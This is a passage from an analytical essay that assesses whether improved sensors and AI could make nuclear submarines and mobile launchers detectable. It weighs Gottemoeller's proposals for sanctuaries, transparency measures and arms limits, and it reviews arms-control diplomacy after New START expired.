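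So power alone doesn't rule the idea out. But clouds block the beam, and they cover the Taiwan Strait between 50% and nearly 80% of the time. Any other object 10 metres across would also register as a possible submarine. CSIS's *Non-acoustic submarine detection* puts the depth limit for such lasers at 200 metres, although some engineers expect 500. Rand gives the declared maximum operating depth of American nuclear submarines as about 240 metres.

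### Forecasts of transparency and China's network

Other specialists expect submarines to become easier to detect. An Australian National University project on the future of missile submarines led to the ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* in 2020. The project's expert panel judged that in most circumstances the oceans are "at least likely" to become transparent by the 2050s, a conclusion quoted in *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines*. This is the most direct support for Gottemoeller's worry, though the panel's forecast is for some years later than hers. An article from City St George's, a London university, suggests that it could happen by the 2030s. The article says AI will combine many kinds of data to predict where submarines will go, much as weather forecasters moved from observing storms to predicting them.

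Prediction of that kind needs a large network of sensors, and China is building one. Defense One's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a planned five-layer system for tracking submarines continuously over wide areas. In a joint exercise near Vladivostok in August 2025, Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared tracking data while practising hunting submarines. Salisbury CND's *Undersea sensor net to turn the ocean transparent* describes one layer of buoys and crewless boats stationed in straits and shallow seas. They collect slow acoustic messages from underwater and pass them to satellites, which gets around one of the main obstacles to any undersea network.

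The performance claims deserve caution. Asia Times reports that some Chinese articles say such a system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would take many layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

For Gottemoeller's argument, the location of a sensor network matters more than the 5% figure. A network in the South and East China Seas would endanger American attack submarines, which have reasons to go there. American missile submarines can stay in the open Pacific or Atlantic and fire from thousands of kilometres away. The same network would help China protect its own missile submarines, so it may first make China's retaliatory force safer. It would bring transparency parity closer only if China could extend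 it across the open ocean, where China would need far more sensors and could not easily defend them.

### If AI speeds up the research itself

The sceptical studies assess existing or proposed technologies. In *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) instead consider what would happen if, by 2030, AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. The following decade would then bring a century of progress, and by 2040 navies would face sensors they might otherwise have expected around 2130. The last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not predict dates. They list how fast AI will advance military science as one of the main things governments need to know.

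The sceptics have a good answer where their case rests on physics. Faster research will not change the fact that a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. At 100 km, the field of the submarine in Rand's example would be about 600,000 times weaker than even the calmest changing background she describes, and demagnetising the hull would weaken it further. Detecting it would require almost perfect prediction of the background as well as a more sensitive instrument. Software faces a similar limit. According to Stefanick, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power, and better AI could not fix this without better data from the sensors.

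Much of the rest of their case depends on how fast technology advances. Sanchez dismissed satellites and lasers because the necessary advances looked implausible in the foreseeable future, but that judgement would no longer hold if a century of progress happened in ten years. The obstacles to the million buoys are cost and upkeep, which cheaper manufacturing and self-repairing machines could reduce. Better batteries would make drones better at tracking submarines. A survey of known methods also can't rule out one that nobody has thought of yet. The quantum magnetometers that changed Gottemoeller's mind are therefore a weaker reason for concern than the possibility that AI will find another way to detect submarines.

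Faster research would also help submarines hide. Rand notes that quantum sensors could let them navigate for longer without outside signals and warn them of nearby trackers, and AI could design quieter machinery or more convincing decoys. But a submarine keeps the same hull and reactor for decades, while a rival can update detection software in weeks and replace drones within a few years. If progress sped up tenfold for both sides, the side searching for submarines could use more of it right away, and submarines already at sea would have to rely on decoys, escorts and changes in how their crews operate.

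## Military responses, negotiated restraint and their reception

Gottemoeller is certain that the United States will look for a military way to protect its retaliatory forces. It has done so before. Mendenhall (2018), in *Fluid Foundations*, recounts how spy planes and satellites exposed land-based weapons to attack early in the Cold War. In 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, ordered a study called STRAT-X, which compared 124 schemes for making missiles harder to destroy, including putting them on trucks, barges or the seabed. Of these, the United States went on to develop a long-range submarine missile, which became Trident.

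That worked because weapons could still be hidden at sea when they could no longer be hidden on land. If sensors could also find weapons at sea, states would have no similar place left to hide them and would have to protect weapons that their rivals could locate.

### Protecting weapons that rivals can find

Exposed forces could stay on high alert, ready to fire before an attack arrives. In *The Standstill Conundrum*, Gottemoeller treats this more as part of the problem than as a solution, because of the pressure to fire early.

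Gottemoeller is more hopeful about concealment. Cyber and quantum technologies could improve decoys and disrupt an attacker's planning. If 100 launchers travel with 400 decoys that software can't tell from the real thing, the attacker has to hit 500 targets. But the defender can't be sure its decoys work, because it doesn't know what differences its rival's software can detect. Similarly, Gottemoeller writes that the United States has never known how "real" the threat to its forces was, but has planned against it for almost 70 years.

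States could also try to shoot down incoming warheads. Gottemoeller objects that defences always leak, which she says undid Ronald Reagan's Star Wars programme. The objection is much stronger for cities than for launchers. Suppose an attacker has located 100 launchers, and every warhead that gets past the defence destroys its target. If the defence stops half the warheads, the attacker must aim seven at each launcher, or 700 in all, to expect fewer than one launcher to survive. If the defence stops only a fifth, three at each are enough. A defence that let half the warheads through would be useless to a city, but it might save a retaliatory force. Gottemoeller reaches roughly the same conclusion with less confidence, writing that with enough defences, some weapons "will likely survive to retaliate. Maybe."

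The riskiest military option on Gottemoeller's list is direct interference with the enemy's command systems. It could keep the enemy's scattered forces from firing together, as a disarming strike requires, but it could also start the war it is meant to prevent. Sisson (2021), in *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that deterrence would break down if a state believed it had disabled its rival's nuclear command network. Anna Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, adds that a state under such an attack might launch early for fear of losing its weapons. Both give high priority to agreements banning these attacks, which would rule out one of Gottemoeller's options.

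Whatever mix the United States chooses, Gottemoeller insists that it must keep up in the technology race. If it fell behind, its forces would be vulnerable while others' were not, which she calls "an immense strategic failure". A lead in sensors would protect American submarines only indirectly, by showing the navy how an enemy might find them and letting it work on countermeasures. That is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker one to deploy a global network that can find everyone else's launchers.

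### Sanctuary

Gottemoeller's first negotiating pathway is an agreement to maintain a sanctuary, under which nuclear states would promise not to target one another's retaliatory forces. She presents it as a declaration that would support other measures.

Outsiders could not check such a promise, because targeting is done in war plans and data files, and a state that broke its word might not reveal it until it attacked. Péczeli considers a comparable pledge not to launch cyber operations against nuclear forces or their command systems. She admits that it would be hard to verify but suggests that the threat of a response in kind could enforce it. That threat is less useful for protecting a sanctuary, because a successful breach destroys the means of responding.

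States would also have to agree on which weapons qualify, since some of the missiles they keep for retaliation could be used in a first strike. Gottemoeller describes a trend towards missiles that come in both nuclear and conventional versions. A general who expects such missiles to hit his bases will want to destroy them first, even if their owner says they are for retaliation.

During the Cold War, strategists proposed solving some of these problems with agreed ocean sanctuaries, where one side's missile submarines would patrol and the other side's anti-submarine forces would stay out. Other proposals would have capped the number of attack submarines or banned them from following missile submarines. The superpowers adopted none of these proposals.

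The map makes the promise more precise but not much easier to check. The most likely intruder is an attack submarine, which is built to avoid detection, so the owner of a sanctuary could police it only by becoming good at finding submarines. A sanctuary also reduces the area a cheating state would have to search. With sensors that reach 10 km, covering a sanctuary of one million square kilometres would take about 3,200 buoys, compared with 95,000 for 30 million square kilometres of open ocean.

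Each superpower was strongly tempted to cheat even when it badly wanted its own submarines left alone. Mendenhall describes how the Soviet Union answered the first American missile submarines with major programmes to hunt them. The United States had much quieter submarines but still invested in tracking the Soviet ones. A war would add another motive, because attack submarines also sink ships and a navy would want to use them wherever they were useful. Russia and China already keep their missile submarines close to home behind their own defences, so with a zone there, the United States would give up access and gain little for its own submarines, which rely on the open ocean.

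Sanctuary looks more practical in space because everyone can know where the protected satellites are, whereas submarines and mobile launchers are safe only while their locations are secret. Péczeli discusses a proposal from researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, including Thomas MacDonald, whose thesis examined the radar tracking of launchers. The United States, Russia and China would agree to keep their satellites at least 700 km from one another's high-altitude satellites, some of which warn of missile attack. If a satellite came closer, the owner of the threatened satellite would have some time to react before the approaching one could strike.

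### Predictability and the right to look

Gottemoeller's second pathway would make retaliatory forces more predictable. States could exchange information about them, discuss how to help them survive, and set up secure lines between leaders. She also mentions strengthening the forces' direct defence. Of these measures, a line between leaders is probably the easiest to maintain. If every weapon were exposed, a president with minutes to judge a warning would want to be able to call the other side, although an attacker could use the same call to lie.

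Discussing survivability is harder, because a government that explains why its launchers are safe gives its rival clues about how to find them, and one that knows they are not safe has a strong reason to bluff. Exchanges work better when they cover things that states do not mind revealing. Péczeli cites a proposal by Linton Brooks, a former head of the US nuclear weapons agency, for the United States and Russia to declare their planned missile defence deployments for, say, the next ten years and give about three years' notice of any change. States could declare surveillance satellites in the same way, but declaring the software that analyses the images would not be useful because nobody could confirm the declaration.

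The most original idea in this pathway is Gottemoeller's suggestion to adapt a New START rule to cover ubiquitous sensors. The rule barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, which are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites. An operator would quickly notice if someone blinded or jammed its satellite, though it might struggle to prove who did it. Russia's incentives are the difficulty, because it would be promising to leave alone the satellites most likely to expose its launchers, and in a conventional war those same satellites would be helping its enemies find its tanks.

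New START also prohibited concealment that would impede this monitoring. If states extended this ban too, they might outlaw some of the decoys and netting that Gottemoeller's military options depend on. A better rule would let crews hide most of the time but require them to bring their launchers into the open on agreed days to be counted.

### Limits on technologies and weapons

Gottemoeller admits that the record of controlling technology "is not encouraging", but her third pathway is to reconsider limits on both technologies and weapons. Péczeli explains that inspectors can count warheads and missiles, but many of the technologies that support them cannot be counted or monitored by satellite. Since many also have civilian uses, states are unlikely to accept a complete ban. She recommends constraining the most dangerous uses of these technologies but not their development.

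Radar satellites can be counted, but capping them might not protect launchers, even if the cap were well below the 50 or more satellites that MacDonald found tracking would take. Allies could pool their satellites, as Lieber and Press assumed in their North Korean case, and a government could take over commercial ones in a crisis. Better software would also get more out of each satellite. Péczeli notes that when the naval powers limited battleships and aircraft carriers in 1922, their competition moved to smaller ships. A cap on satellites would probably move competition into software, where nobody could see it.

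Limits on warheads, an older kind of limit, might do more. On the rough assumptions used earlier for mobile missiles, an attacker who knows where a launcher was half an hour ago needs about 44 warheads to be sure of destroying it. Under New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, the attacker could cover about 35 launchers, with none left for silos, submarine bases or other targets. Warhead limits would therefore help launchers survive even as sensors improve, and states know how to verify these limits. Gottemoeller wants to keep them as protection against a sudden build-up, and they may be the most useful part of her third pathway.

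### Better sensors and better treaties

Gottemoeller argues that the sensors that threaten nuclear forces will also make agreements easier to verify. This is partly right, because an attacker has to locate nearly every launcher at the same moment, while an inspector needs to count them and can take weeks. Satellite passes six times a day are too infrequent to target a moving launcher, but they will easily detect a new garrison under construction. Better sensors could therefore help inspectors more than attackers for some years, at least on land.

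Russia stopped implementing New START in February 2023, which tested how much could be monitored from a distance. In her Senate testimony, *Strategic competition in an unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty environment* (2026), Gottemoeller said that the United States had still been able to confirm Russia's deployments with national technical means. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), however, the State Department's compliance report said that it could not confirm Russian compliance without verification tools. The two statements may refer to different things, since a satellite can count launchers but not the warheads inside a missile. At the same hearing, Gottemoeller said that "on-site inspection is vital". Before the suspension, New START had produced more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications.

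Gottemoeller's claim about verification therefore holds best for the weapons that treaties have always limited. Cameras cannot show whether a rival has kept a promise not to target submarines, or what the rival's software can recognise.

This makes it harder to race for better sensors while negotiating restraint in their use. Sisson also recommends that the United States keep investing in surveillance while seeking mutual controls on how states use it. These aims do not contradict each other, since the superpowers built missiles and limited them at the same time. But a government that promises not to turn its sensors on a rival's launchers keeps the sensors and its records of where the launchers have been, whereas a missile scrapped under a treaty is gone. As the sensors improve, the government would gain more by breaking its promise, and its rival would have more reason to expect it to.

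Gottemoeller hopes that shared vulnerability will give states a common interest in restraint. But if some states lose concealment before others, those that are ahead have much less reason to bargain. Péczeli thinks this is already an obstacle, because Russia and China are unlikely to negotiate seriously while they believe they can outcompete the United States. She suggests that Washington may need to gain leverage first, though she acknowledges it is hard to persuade voters to pay for an advantage the government plans to give away.

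She also observes that the easiest agreements cover things that states have already decided not to do. That is an argument for negotiating over submarines now, while hunting them across the open ocean is still impractical and states would give up little by promising not to do it. The promise would be harder to keep once someone found a way to hunt them.

### Replies and parallel arguments

It is unclear how many specialists have answered the essay directly. Rand's dissertation on quantum sensing cites it among recent warnings about submarines. Péczeli's article covers much of the same ground as the three pathways but does not cite the essay, and its notes list only one work by Gottemoeller, a 2012 speech. Sisson's paper, which appeared only a month after the essay, does not cite it either. These writers' views are evidence of how specialists see the problem, but not of what they think of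 Gottemoeller's essay.

Sisson comes closest to Gottemoeller's premise. She expects hiding to become increasingly difficult on land and eventually at sea. In the meantime, she would strengthen American bombers and submarines, because she thinks the ocean will remain hard to search the longest.

In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, instead urges the United States to abandon mutual vulnerability, which he describes as an agreement to hold each other's national existence hostage. He wants more kinds of nuclear weapons and a much larger missile defence of the American homeland. With such a defence, an enemy could no longer fire just a handful of missiles as a signal. It would have to fire dozens or hundreds, knowing that the American reply would be severe.

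Peters does not cite the essay, but he agrees with Gottemoeller about more than his title suggests. He calls a secure second strike "the ultimate stabilizing factor" among three nuclear peers, but he rejects leaving the American population undefended. He also raises the possibility, which the essay neglects, that two states could together disarm a third even if neither could alone. Five equally exposed forces would not be equally safe if two of their owners pooled their sensors and warheads. China and Russia have already shared submarine-tracking data in an exercise.

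The weakness in Peters's programme is how it would combine with better sensors. Suppose a homeland defence stops 80% of incoming missiles. If Russia fired 100, about 20 would get through. If an American first strike had already destroyed all but five, only about one would get through. Moscow and Beijing could reasonably see the sensors and the shield as parts of one plan. Peters answers that the United States did not attack in the first 15 years of the Cold War, when it had a large nuclear advantage. That is some evidence of American restraint, but it gives a rival little reassurance about a future president and does not show what the rival would do in the meantime.

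In 2021 Gottemoeller cited Matthew Kroenig's article on China's silos and "the Arms-Control Fantasy" as an example of expert scepticism about negotiation. Five years later, in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) called for talks among the United States, Russia and China. They argue that China's rise, with a projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, has made two-sided treaties inadequate. According to the Atlantic Council, they think an agreement is unlikely soon but that negotiating could still serve American interests. This is somewhat closer to Gottemoeller's general view that diplomacy is worth trying, but is not an endorsement of sanctuaries or limits on sensors.

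### Diplomacy after New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its numerical limits, but not its verification measures, for another year. CISAC's *What comes after New START?* reports that Washington ignored the offer. Donald Trump instead called for a new and better treaty. *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said real arms control had to include China. China still refuses to discuss limits.

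Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, notes that the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, and that nuclear states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. It sees more promise in agreements on AI and nuclear weapons, arguing that armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. Software that analyses images the United States already collects may be adopted faster, since it needs no new weapons or units.

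In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) proposes a more traditional treaty between the United States and Russia, based on inspections and data exchanges. He would drop numerical limits or set them above New START's, so that the United States could respond to China. He is critical of "aspirational" proposals that depend on shared ideas about stability, and a sanctuary declaration would probably count as one. But his treaty would do less to protect mobile launchers than one with low limits on warheads.

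Gottemoeller's recent proposals are more modest than her pathways of 2021. In her February testimony she supported keeping New START's limits for one more year, mainly so that the United States would not face a rapid Russian build-up while it prepared for China's. She also named two priorities for talks with Russia and China, or with all five recognised nuclear powers. The first was to discuss what the moratorium on nuclear testing permits, and to include a joint experiment to improve monitoring. The second was to discuss how states can defend themselves against the spread of missiles and drones while keeping their nuclear deterrents viable. She repeated both priorities three days later in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*.

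Neither text returns to the argument that sensors will expose launchers and submarines. The second priority also concerns secure retaliation, since missiles that survive a first strike deter nobody if the other side can shoot them down. On technology more broadly, Gottemoeller told the senators only that "we have not yet understood" the role it will play in disrupting or sustaining nuclear stability, and that it would be a vital subject for future talks.
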